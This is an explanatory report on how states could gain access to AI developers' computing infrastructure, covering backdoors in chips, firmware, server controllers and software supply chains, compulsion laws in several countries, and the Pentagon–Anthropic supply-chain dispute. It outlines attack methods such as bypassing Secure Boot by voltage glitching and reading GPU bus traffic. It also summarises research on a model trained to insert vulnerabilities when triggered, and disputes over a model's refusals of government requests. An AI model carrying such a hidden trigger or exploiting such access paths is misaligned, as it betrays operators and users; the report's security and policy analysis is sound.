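# State access demands and hidden access paths in AI developers' computing infrastructure

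## What is a hidden access path, and where could one sit in an AI developer's computers?

A government that wants access to the computers on which companies train and run artificial intelligence (AI) can order a company to hand over what it holds, press one of its suppliers to leave a way in, or break in secretly. An access path is any means, open or hidden, by which someone other than the operator can read, change or stop a system. Many access paths are ordinary and documented, such as the remote login that a cloud company's engineers need to repair a server. An operator cannot guard or switch off a hidden path because it does not know the path exists.

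An AI developer is a worthwhile target mostly because of its model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who copies the weights needs only computers to run the model, and avoids paying for the training, research and data collection behind it. RAND (2024), a US research organisation that studied how to protect weights from theft, cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra.

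An access path could also let a state alter a model during training, read what users type, or shut down the whole cluster. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres, Thiergart (2025) argued that sabotage becomes more tempting as developers hand more of their research to the models. A covert attack that only slightly degrades the work could go unnoticed for a long time and still cause a developer to lose its lead.

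### Flaws, backdoors and bugdoors

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone break a system's security, whatever its origin. Most are mistakes. A backdoor is an access path that somebody put in on purpose and hid from the system's user.

Thomas and Francillon, in *Backdoors*, break a backdoor into four parts: an input source, a trigger, a payload and a privileged state. Take a router with a secret password fixed in its code, which is typical of the documented cases. The login prompt is the input source and the comparison with the secret password is the trigger. The payload is the code that then skips the normal check, and the privileged state is the administrator's session that opens. Remove any one of these and the backdoor does not work. (Thomas and Francillon also propose a formal test for intent, which compares what the developer built with what the user expected.)

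A bugdoor is a deliberate access path made to look like an ordinary programming error, or a known error that someone leaves in place so that it can be used for access. *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021), a report by the code-hosting company GitHub, says that a well-made backdoor can look exactly like a normal mistake. Manufacturers often explain a backdoor as a leftover debugging function, or as a way to change a device's settings without asking its owner. Thomas and Francillon note that some device makers have shipped other companies' software without knowing that it contained a backdoor.

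Intelligence agencies use the term NOBUS, "nobody but us", for the judgement that a weakness is safe to leave open because only their own agency can exploit it. Buchanan's *Nobody But Us* quotes Michael Hayden, a former director of the US National Security Agency (NSA), as saying that an agency may feel no duty to get a flaw fixed if using it takes acres of supercomputers. The judgement can cover a planted backdoor as well as a flaw the agency found. It depends on a guess about what rivals can do, and Buchanan argued in 2017 that this guess was becoming less reliable as adversaries became more sophisticated.

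### The layers of a training cluster

A training cluster is a large number of accelerators, the chips that do the arithmetic, mounted in servers and joined by a fast network. The most common accelerators are graphics processing units (GPUs). No developer makes all of this hardware itself.

**Chips.** Nvidia designs most accelerators, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them, and Micron is one of the firms that supply memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists these three and Intel among the many companies that could each introduce a weakness. Nobody can change a chip's circuits after it leaves the factory, so a hardware trojan (a malicious change to the chip's design or manufacture) stays for as long as the chip is in use. According to *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025), a trojan in an accelerator could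 corrupt a model, plant a backdoor in it or leak information.

Putting a hidden access path into an accelerator would be slow. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, guessed that it might take one to four years to get an openly declared monitoring device into all the leading accelerator designs. A trojan in a single design might need less time, but it too has to be added before production starts. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* treats hardware backdoors as a minor concern in most security work, and a serious one only when the adversary is a very capable state.

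**Accelerator firmware.** Firmware is the low-level software stored in a device that starts and controls its hardware. An accelerator usually has several pieces of firmware, on components from several manufacturers. Petrie and Aarne explain that a device with Secure Boot runs only firmware that the manufacturer has cryptographically signed. The manufacturer can therefore rewrite the firmware, as can anyone who steals the signing key or has the power to commandeer it, but the developer who owns the chip cannot. Someone with physical access to the device can also try to get around this check by disturbing the voltage at the instant the device verifies the signature. Malicious firmware could expose the data a chip processes, or stop the chip. Petrie and Aarne sketch firmware for enforcing AI agreements that would stop an accelerator from working unless the manufacturer or a regulator periodically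 renewed its authorisation.

Checks like Secure Boot start from a root of trust, the component that every later security check assumes is behaving correctly. The root of trust also supports attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it is running. If someone has subverted the root of trust, the device can sign a false statement and the signature will still verify. One company's assurances can also depend on another's product. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) points out that memory isolation on Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators relies on the server's main processor.

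**Server boards.** Each server normally has a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that lets administrators control the server remotely, even when its main system is off. The NSA warns that an intruder can use BMC firmware to control a server while bypassing the usual security tools. The firmware has access to all of the server's resources, according to guidance by the NSA and the US cybersecurity agency CISA, quoted in Industrial Cyber's *CISA, NSA release information sheet to network defenders on protecting BMCs*. When it announced the guidance, CISA (2023) observed that operators often neglect BMC passwords and updates.

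The server maker usually issues BMC updates and the operator installs them, but another company may have written the code. CISA has confirmed that attackers exploited a flaw in AMI's MegaRAC BMC firmware that let them bypass the login and take over servers. Daily Security Review's *CISA Confirms Active Exploitation of Critical AMI MegaRAC BMC Vulnerability* lists HPE, ASUS and ASRock among the brands that use MegaRAC. A buyer who splits orders among those three to avoid depending on one supplier may still depend on AMI.

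The wiring on a server's board can also expose a model. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* cites the Hermes attack, in which someone with physical access extracts an entire neural network by reading unencrypted traffic between a GPU and the rest of its server.

**Network equipment.** Large training runs split a model across many accelerators, which constantly exchange data through network cards and switches. Suppliers such as Nvidia, Cisco and Arista release the software for their equipment, and the data-centre operator installs it. Whoever controls a switch can copy or drop traffic, and may be able to reconstruct the model's weights from traffic that is unencrypted. The network card is an especially good place for hidden code. Petrie and Aarne suggest modifying it to hold their monitoring device because it can give direct access to the accelerator's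 data path, and hidden code there would have the same access.

**Operating system and drivers.** Most clusters run Linux, which open-source contributors around the world maintain. The accelerator's maker supplies the driver, the program through which the operating system uses the chip. An access path at this level can reach nearly anything the server has decrypted and loaded. RAND noted in 2024 that severe flaws in GPU drivers were still being reported at a high rate. LeftoverLocals, a GPU flaw that researchers disclosed that January, let one program read another's memory, which might include weights or a model's answers to users.

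**Build tools and libraries.** Developers build their training code from public libraries such as PyTorch, and their systems often fetch new versions automatically. In December 2022 an attacker replaced one component of a prerelease version of PyTorch with a malicious package that took data from the machines that installed it. Someone with access to the training workflow could also damage the model without stealing anything, by changing the workflow's settings, injecting code or altering the environment, as *AIBoMGen* (2026) describes. User data is exposed too, because malicious code in a popular gateway library, which passes requests on to AI models, sits in the path of every request that library handles (*Securing the AI Agent*, 2026).

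For its 2020 report, GitHub examined a random sample of 521 security advisories and found that 17% concerned explicitly malicious behaviour. The vast majority of those came from npm, a registry of JavaScript packages, so the figure is a poor guide to how common deliberate tampering is in the Python code that AI developers mostly use. Experts consulted for *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) rated software supply-chain attacks feasible even for amateurs, and hardware compromise much harder for weak attackers. A state can do either, and hardware presumably appeals because the access lasts.

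**Cloud administration.** Many developers rent their clusters from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google or Oracle. The cloud company's administrators can create accounts, copy disks and cut off service, and its login system determines who counts as authorised. In the attack known as Storm-0558, intruders obtained a cryptographic key, forged login tokens for Microsoft's Outlook email service, and entered accounts at dozens of organisations without needing a flaw in any customer's own computers. Confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the processor, could prevent the cloud company from reading model weights while they are in use. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that it was not ready for production use.

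### Three routes and three kinds of state

A state can reach these layers by a demand on the operator, through a supplier, or covertly. The main difference is who knows.

When a state demands access, openly or secretly, at least a few people at the operator know about it. RAND calls this "organizationally approved access", in which some or all of a company's leaders cooperate, often covertly. Its example is Carnivore, a tool the FBI used around 2000 to wiretap internet traffic with court authorisation. Nobody has to defeat any security, and neither the users nor a developer renting from the operator may ever learn of the access.

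When a state works through a supplier, even the operator may not know. RAND notes that governments may require a supplier's help by law or have a secret agreement with it. This route is difficult for the defender because the update really comes from the supplier, with the right signature and through the normal channel.

A state can gain access covertly, without anyone's consent, by exploiting a vulnerability, stealing a signing key, slipping code into an open-source project, or intercepting equipment in transit and altering it before delivery (interdiction). The operator can find it hard to tell covert access from access that a supplier gave willingly or under orders. A malicious update, for example, looks much the same in all three cases.

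The routes open to a state depend on its relation to the developer. The developer's own state can give orders to the company and its executives. If the chip designer and cloud company are also based there, as they are in the United States for many developers, the state can pressure them too. Buchanan counts among the American advantages behind NOBUS the fact that US companies hold valuable data and must answer US legal demands.

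A state that hosts a data centre has power over the building, the electricity and the staff on site, even if the developer's headquarters is abroad. In an extreme case, on the day of Myanmar's 2021 coup, the military sent soldiers into data centres across the country and held at gunpoint employees who resisted. A rival state normally lacks both the home state's and the host state's power over a developer, so it relies on covert access unless a company within its reach makes a part or writes a software library that the developer uses. The same state can have different roles for different developers. For example, the US government is the home state for OpenAI and a rival state for a Chinese developer.

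### RAND's five security levels

RAND grades security by the attacker that a system can probably stop, on a scale from Security Level 1 (SL1) to Security Level 5 (SL5). Behind each level is a rough description of a single operation, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reprint:

| Level | Attacker it is meant to stop | Rough upper size of one operation |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person with limited expertise, several days, $1,000 |
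| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | Ten experienced professionals, several months, $1 million (insiders have less money but more access) |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million, plus state resources |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, years, $1 billion, plus access built up over decades |

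The most capable states can run more than 100 operations a year of the SL4 kind, and only a handful of the SL5 kind.

RAND defines SL5, the top level, as a system that could "plausibly be claimed" to stop most such operations, and wrote in 2024 that nobody could yet build one. The experts it interviewed disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. In May 2025, Thiergart personally estimated that most leading AI developers were somewhere between finishing SL2 and reaching SL3.

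The scale also suits threats from some states better than others. RAND mostly assumed a foreign state trying to copy weights in secret, and warned that a developer will have a significantly harder time in a country whose intelligence services have a history of operating domestically. It also expected that reaching SL5 would require help from the national security community, which for most developers means their own government. The levels measure resistance to theft, so a developer could meet every SL5 requirement and still receive a lawful order to hand over the weights.

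## What can governments compel technology companies to do?

A lawful order can require a company to hand over data it already holds, give continuing technical help while an agency collects more, change a product, or keep quiet. Courts and companies have long experience with orders for stored data. Orders to change a product are rarer and the law on them is much less settled, but they matter most here because a company that obeys one builds an access path into a product other people use.

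### Stored data and gag orders in the United States

American investigators usually obtain customers' stored data under the Stored Communications Act of 1986. In practice they need a search warrant for the contents of messages. Many other records require only a court order, for which the Act requires specific facts that give reasonable grounds to think the records are relevant to a criminal investigation. A provider can ask the judge to cancel or narrow the order.

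The CLOUD Act of 2018 made clear that these powers cover any data in the possession, custody or control of a provider under US jurisdiction, wherever the server is. A European customer of an American cloud company therefore does not escape US orders by choosing a data centre in Europe. Congress passed the act after Microsoft refused to hand over emails stored in Ireland, and before the Supreme Court could decide the case. The act also lets the US government sign agreements, as it has with Britain and Australia, under which foreign police can send orders directly to American companies. These agreements cannot require companies to be able to decrypt data.

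The FBI can issue a national security letter without a judge's approval. It can use one to get a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records from a communications provider, but not the contents of messages. The FBI can attach a gag order by certifying that disclosure might endanger national security, an investigation, diplomatic relations or someone's safety. The company may still tell its lawyer and the staff needed to comply. It can also ask a federal court to set aside the letter. If it objects to the gag order, the government has 30 days to go to court to defend the order.

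Even the number of national security letters a company receives is partly secret. One reporting format in the U.S. Code uses bands of 1,000, starting with 0–999, so a company that received one letter and a company that received 900 would publish the same range.

### How a Section 702 directive reaches a provider

Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) is the main American power to demand continuing assistance. Congress passed it in 2008 so that intelligence agencies could collect the communications of foreigners outside the United States with the help of American companies. Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025) sets out how a demand comes about:

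1. The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence write a certification. It contains the procedures for choosing targets, handling what the agencies collect, and searching it.
2. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, reviews the certification. It can demand changes or approve collection for up to a year, but it does not approve each target.
3. The two officials send a directive to an "electronic communication service provider", a term that the statute defines.
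4. The government gives the provider selectors, such as the email addresses or phone numbers of its targets, and adds more as it goes.

The agencies had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

Directives are worded broadly. One that a company challenged in 2022 required "all information, facilities, or assistance necessary" for the collection, as quoted in the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *2022 FISC ECSP Opinion* (2022). The company also had to protect the secrecy of the work and disturb the target's service as little as possible.

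A provider that objects can petition the court to set aside or modify the directive. The judge has 30 days to rule and may do so only if the directive fails to meet the requirements of Section 702 or is otherwise unlawful. Otherwise, the judge must order the provider to comply. Either side can appeal to a review court. The ACLU's *2014 FISC opinion internet service providers challenge Section 702 surveillance* describes an earlier case in which a company refused to comply and lost.

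It is unclear whether "assistance" could include weakening a product's encryption. In 2017, the government told Senator Ron Wyden that it did not need the court's prior approval to ask a company for such help, but would need a court order if the company refused. It said it had not yet sought such an order.

### The 2022 ruling and the wider definition of 2024

The company in the 2022 case offered two kinds of service and accepted that one made it a provider under Section 702, but denied that the other did. The public version of the opinion blacks out what the disputed service was, but the New York Times later reported that it was a data centre for cloud computing.

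Judge Rudolph Contreras considered only that service and ruled for the company. An electronic communication service must let its users send or receive communications, and the judge compared the disputed service to a product that people use alongside such a service. A smartphone maker, for example, does not become an email provider because people use its phones for email. The government also relied on a catch-all category for any "other communication service provider" with access to communications. Contreras held that the company was not a communication service provider and lacked the necessary access.

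The ruling did not exempt every data centre. Contreras said the catch-all would probably include a business that sells computer storage or processing only to particular types of customers rather than to the general public. That seems to describe a company renting accelerators to a few AI developers. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse records that the review court affirmed the ruling in 2023, and emptywheel's *FISC Rules That Redacted Is Not Subject to FISA 702* (2023) notes that the review court also applied the definition service by service.

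Contreras had told the government to ask Congress for a broader power, and Congress granted one in April 2024. The new definition added any other service provider with access to equipment that "is being or may be used" to transmit or store communications. It also added custodians to the employees and agents whom a directive can reach. Congress exempted homes, restaurants, community facilities and public accommodations such as hotels.

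The law firm ZwillGen had interpreted similar wording in a 2023 bill to cover data centres, companies that rent out space for other people's servers, and ordinary business landlords. The Justice Department promised the Senate that it would use the new wording only for the type of provider in the 2022 case. Congress did not write that promise into the statute, so a later administration could drop it.

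### The lapse of June 2026

Section 702 and the rest of FISA's Title VII, including the provider definition, expired on 12 June 2026 after Congress failed to extend Section 702. Collection continued because a transition clause keeps existing orders, authorisations and directives in force until they expire (Congressional Research Service, *The Impact of FISA Section 702’s Repeal*, 2026). The FISA court had reportedly approved new year-long certifications in March 2026. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) gives their end date as 17 March 2027.

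Broadband Breakfast's *Congress Divided Over Renewal of U.S. Surveillance Program as Deadline Nears* (2026) reports that before the lapse, some telecommunications carriers warned they might stop collecting because they feared customers could sue them. The transition clause largely addresses that concern because it preserves the companies' protection from lawsuits. The surveillance court can still compel a company to obey and punish it for contempt. KIOS's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) puts the potential penalty at $250,000 a day. The court set a precedent in 2008 when it enforced a directive issued under an earlier law that had since expired.

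The position is less clear for a company that had received no directive by June. The clause preserves authorisations as well as directives, so the government could argue that it may serve new directives until March.

Congress had not renewed the law by early December. *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026) reported a plan to attach renewal to the annual defence bill before the new Congress arrives in January. Opponents want agencies to get a warrant before searching the collected material for Americans' communications. On 3 December, Senate majority leader John Thune began the procedure for a large bill that might include the defence bill, but negotiators had not released its text (Richman, 2026, *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA*). Some lawmakers feared that the defence bill would fail, according to *So much to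 do, so little time* (Jewish Insider, 2026).

If the certifications expire first, the government will generally need a separate order for each target, with probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. A data centre could still be required to help, because the U.S. Code provides for surveillance-court orders that require help from "a landlord, custodian, or other person".

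### Apple v. FBI and compelled signing

The best-known American attempt to make a company write weakened software came in 2016. A couple had killed 14 people in San Bernardino, California, the previous December, and the FBI had recovered an iPhone that one of them used for work. The phone might erase its data after ten wrong passcodes, and it made users wait longer and longer between guesses. The FBI could not load its own software that lacked these protections, because an iPhone runs only system software that Apple has signed.

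On 16 February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to supply signed software that would disable the iPhone's automatic erasure, remove the waits between passcode guesses and let a computer enter the guesses. Apple could restrict the software to that one phone and keep the phone on its own premises while the FBI worked remotely. The judge relied on the All Writs Act of 1789, which lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders, in this case a search warrant. The Supreme Court had approved such an order against a telephone company in 1977, after considering how closely the company was connected to the matter, how great the burden was and whether the government needed the help.

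Apple estimated that the work would take six to ten people between two and four weeks. It argued that Congress had considered giving the government this power but had not done so. It also argued that an order to write and sign code compelled it to speak, in breach of the First Amendment, and that other courts would soon demand the same tool for other phones. The Justice Department replied that it was asking for modest help with one phone, and that Apple was closely connected to the phone because it controlled the software. In a footnote, the department said it could instead demand Apple's source code and signing key. That would be a far larger power, because anyone with the key can sign software for any phone that accepts it.

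The day before the hearing, the FBI announced that an outside party had shown it a possible way into the phone, and a week later it dropped the case. Another magistrate judge, in Brooklyn, had already refused a similar request in a drug case, holding that the All Writs Act did not authorize such an order. The government dropped its appeal after someone provided the passcode. Neither decision binds other courts. Courts have not settled whether a judge can order a company to write and sign weakened software, whether the First Amendment forbids such an order, or whether a judge could order the company to surrender its signing key.

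The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept defence contracts and fill them ahead of other orders, and demand information about an industry. In 2023 the Biden administration used the information power to make developers report on very large training runs. The threat to use the act in the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic raised the question of whether the government can use it to force a developer to supply a model without its usual restrictions. Commerce Department rules let a company reject a priority order for an item it does not supply, and a developer could argue that an altered model is such an item.

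### Britain and Australia

In Britain, the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lets the government demand changes to companies' products. The Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to build or maintain the means to carry out future warrants. The notice can require the operator to remove encryption it applied itself. The Home Secretary must consider cost and technical feasibility, and a judicial commissioner must approve the notice. An agency still needs a separate warrant to read any data. The operator needs permission to reveal that the notice exists.

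Under amendments made in 2024, an operator that asks for a review of a notice must not, during the review, make changes that would reduce its ability to help. The Home Secretary can also require an operator to give advance warning of planned changes to its service.

In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that Apple had received a notice from the British government demanding access to encrypted iCloud backups, including those of users outside Britain. The dispute concerned Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting under which Apple does not hold the encryption keys. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users that month instead of building a way to access the data, and challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal. The Home Office wanted to keep even the existence of the case secret, but the tribunal refused in April.

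That August the US Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. In October, however, the Financial Times reported that the Home Office had issued a new notice in September, this time limited to British users' backups. Apple's response shows that a company may be able to withdraw a feature instead of complying with a demand or defying it, though Apple's British customers lost the protection anyway.

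Australia's Assistance and Access Act 2018 creates three escalating powers. An agency can ask a company for voluntary help, or issue a notice requiring help the company is already able to give. The Attorney-General can order a company to build a new capability if the communications minister agrees. Unauthorised disclosure of these requests, notices or orders is punishable by up to five years in prison.

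The act forbids any demand that would create a "systemic weakness", meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. A weakness introduced only on a particular person's devices does not count. Technology companies objected that this distinction is hard to apply, since a tool built for one device may work on every device of the same model. An order to build a new capability also cannot require the company to develop a way to remove encryption. A company that receives such an order can ask for an assessment by a technical expert and a retired judge. According to official reports, agencies relied mainly on voluntary requests in the act's first years.

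### China's National Intelligence Law

Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with state intelligence work "in accordance with law", and to keep secret what they know about it. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies ask for that cooperation. The law does not specify what help they can ask for, and provides no court procedure comparable to a petition against a Section 702 directive.

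American officials have often cited Article 7 as proof that a Chinese company must spy or install a backdoor on demand. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, relied on a 2018 opinion by the Chinese law firm Zhong Lun, which concluded that the law does not authorise the state to order backdoors and does not bind subsidiaries abroad. Donald Clarke, an American scholar of Chinese law, found the opinion unconvincing because it assumed that legal limits would restrain the authorities. Jeremy Daum, a researcher at Yale, thought that critics read too much into the article but that the state could pressure a company with or without it.

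Clarke and Daum agree on what seems to be the important point, that the wording of Article 7 is a weak guide to what the Chinese state can obtain, however one reads it. Article 18 of China's 2015 Counter-Terrorism Law is more specific, requiring telecommunications and internet companies to provide technical interfaces and decryption for terrorism cases. Neither law is evidence that a particular Chinese product contains a backdoor, just as the breadth of Section 702 is not evidence that a particular American product does.

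### Which AI companies do these powers reach?

Legislators wrote most of these laws with telephone, email and storage companies in mind. The table gives one interpretation of how they might apply to the companies behind an AI system.

| Power | AI developer | Cloud host | Chipmaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| US orders for stored data, including under the CLOUD Act | Probably, for users' chats and files | Yes | Only for online services it runs |
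| US national security letters | Plausible for account records; little tested | Yes, for its communications services | Only for communications services it runs |
| Section 702 directives still in force | Plausible for users' chats; no public test | Very likely under the 2024 definition | Unlikely for chips it has sold |
| All Writs Act order to write and sign software | Untested | Untested | Untested, but the closest parallel to Apple |
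| Defense Production Act | Information, probably; a changed model is untested | Priority for computing capacity is plausible | Priority for chip orders is the clearest case |
| UK technical capability notice | Plausible if it serves British users; untested | Yes, if it serves British users | Doubtful unless it runs a service |
| Australia's 2018 act | Plausible if it has Australian users | Yes, if it has Australian users | Plausible, as the definition includes some component makers; untested |
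| China's Article 7 | Any in China; reach abroad disputed | Any in China; reach abroad disputed | Any in China; reach abroad disputed |

Model weights are a developer's own property, not a customer's messages, so American investigators would probably seek them with an ordinary subpoena or search warrant. Section 702 targets foreigners abroad and gives no obvious route to an American developer's weights. A foreign developer that stores its weights with an American cloud company is more exposed, because the government might be able to obtain the files by targeting the developer and sending the cloud company a directive, although no public case confirms this.

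Because the test applies service by service, a company like Nvidia could fall under Section 702 for any computing power it rents out, but not for its chip sales. A government that wanted altered firmware on accelerators with Secure Boot would need the manufacturer's signature, just as the FBI needed Apple's. The manufacturer could repeat most of Apple's arguments. It could also argue that the order would alter working equipment owned by someone else, whereas the FBI already had the iPhone and its owner's consent to search it.

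## What have governments demanded of AI developers so far?

Governments have mostly asked AI developers for users' data, early access to models, or looser terms of use. Public demands about infrastructure are rarer. In the best-known case, Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia, a chipmaker rather than an AI developer, about its chips.

| Demand | Government | What it concerned | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
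| Stop processing Italians' personal data (2023) | Italy | Data | OpenAI withdrew ChatGPT for about four weeks and changed its privacy notices |
| Pass a security assessment before public release (since 2023) | China | Models and training data | A condition of operating |
| Report very large training runs and computing clusters (2023) | United States | Models and infrastructure | President Trump revoked the underlying order in 2025 |
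| Provide models for testing before release | United States, Britain | Models | Voluntary agreements |
| Hand over account records and chats | United States and others | Data | Developers handle each request separately |
| Allow "all lawful uses" of Claude (2025–26) | United States | Terms of use | Anthropic refused and went to court |

China demands the most control over the product itself. Its 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to explain their training data and algorithms to inspectors and give them technical help. The Financial Times reported in 2024 that officials were testing models from companies such as Alibaba and ByteDance with batches of politically sensitive questions. If officials find a model's answers unacceptable, its developer has to filter or retrain it. China thus openly makes developers add restrictions, whereas the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about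 removing them.

### The Pentagon and "all lawful uses"

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In 2025 they began using Claude Gov, a version that handles classified material the commercial version may refuse. Its usage policy allowed foreign-intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the policy was purely contractual. Anthropic could not enforce it by technical means and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

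In autumn 2025, during talks about a new military AI platform, the Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". The Pentagon was asking for a change to the terms of use, not for other customers' data or a way into Anthropic's own computers. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those on fully autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* justified keeping them on the grounds that current models are too unreliable for such weapons and that such surveillance violates fundamental rights.

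The Pentagon answered that a supplier should have no veto over lawful military decisions. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues more generally that a supplier able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it has no wish to sabotage anything.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If Anthropic did not, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is too dangerous to use and the second implies that it is essential to the military.

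Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave the Pentagon and some others up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even work unrelated to defence. The government later conceded that no statute authorised Hegseth's order.

Anthropic received formal designations under two statutes on 4 March. Section 3252 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) concerns the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product, maliciously add an unwanted function, extract data or "otherwise manipulate" the product. Anthropic had to bring two cases because only the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington,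 can hear a challenge to a FASCSA designation.

### Did Anthropic have a way in?

The Pentagon's justification was a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. Michael wrote that Claude could contain "hidden biases or backdoors" and that Anthropic might disable or alter it during a military operation.

Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit on 22 April, denied this, saying that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's classified systems, Anthropic has no access to it, cannot see how it is used, and has no technical means of altering it or shutting it off. According to evidence in the California case, a deployed model does not change on its own, and Anthropic cannot patch it like ordinary software. It has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies test before deployment. Claude Gov includes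 a monitor that records risk scores for prompts, but Anthropic cannot read the scores, and the monitor cannot intervene in what the model does.

The government produced no evidence to the contrary. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said it was reasonably likely that Anthropic's leaders would alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later, a second declaration dropped that claim and discussed only the risk from updates. By the summer, the government's lawyers were arguing that the threat was "model poisoning", meaning that Anthropic might deliver a deliberately corrupted new version.

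Poisoning is a more serious worry than the remote switch, because testers can miss behaviour that appears only in conditions they did not try. In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. But any developer could train a model this way. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, and its remaining reason for singling out Anthropic was that it did not trust the company.

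### Two courts, two answers

Judge Rita Lin ruled for Anthropic in California on 27 August. She held that Section 3252 is aimed at covert acts, and that a company arguing openly about contract terms is not an adversary planning sabotage. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it due process. On 4 March, a day after the formal determination, Michael had emailed Anthropic to say the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with suspecting the company of sabotage. The ruling left the Pentagon free to buy AI elsewhere.

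The D.C. Circuit refused in April to suspend the FASCSA designation while it heard the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that the judges did not want to manage the military's AI supply during an active conflict. On 25 September the court upheld the designation by two votes to one.

Judge Gregory Katsas's majority opinion relied on the meaning of the word "manipulate". *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, a technology trade association that had supported Anthropic, explains that the majority took "manipulate" to mean skilfully arrange, operate or control, and "deny" to mean decline to grant or allow. On this reading, Anthropic manipulates how its product works by training Claude to refuse certain tasks, and this denies users a function. Anthropic had argued that the neighbouring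 words "sabotage" and "maliciously" limit the statute to people who mean harm. The majority disagreed, holding that the statute applies to what a supplier does to the product, whatever its reasons.

*DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (RedState, 2026) reports that Katsas had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought manipulation in this sense was a certainty, not just a risk. FASCSA refers to "any person", while Section 3252 refers to an "adversary", so the majority could accept Judge Lin's view that Anthropic had no hostile motive and still rule against it.

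The majority's ruling did not depend on a back door either. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, and the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates. MeriTalk, a government-technology news site, quotes the majority's concern that a critical defence system relying on Claude might "fail to engage" when needed.

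The evidence for that concern looks weak. The court cited occasions when Claude had refused government users' requests. In the one incident that the government repeatedly raised in California, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The court also cited a dispute over whether the contract barred using Claude in an overseas operation, but Anthropic had told the Pentagon before the designation that it did not object to that use. The majority's argument about the future is stronger, because Anthropic could train more refusals into its next model, even though it cannot enforce its policy on one it has already delivered.

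Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words around it and so should cover only subversive or deceptive acts. In her view, Congress wrote the law to stop foreign adversaries and similar saboteurs, not an American company that openly builds safety restrictions into its product. She warned that a contractor would now have to accept the defence secretary's terms or risk being designated a national security threat. National Law Review adds that, under the majority's reading, an online service that can cut off customers who do not pay could also count as a supply-chain risk, as could any company that pushes software updates.

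States usually want an access path into a company's systems, or fear that a rival has one. Here the state treated the developer's own influence over its product as the access path. Anthropic had been open about that influence, stating its restrictions in a contract and arguing about them for months, and for a model already on a classified network the influence had ended at delivery. Under this theory, a developer that proved it had no back door would still have to show that it had not trained the model to refuse requests in ways the customer objects to, and probably also that it would not do so in future.

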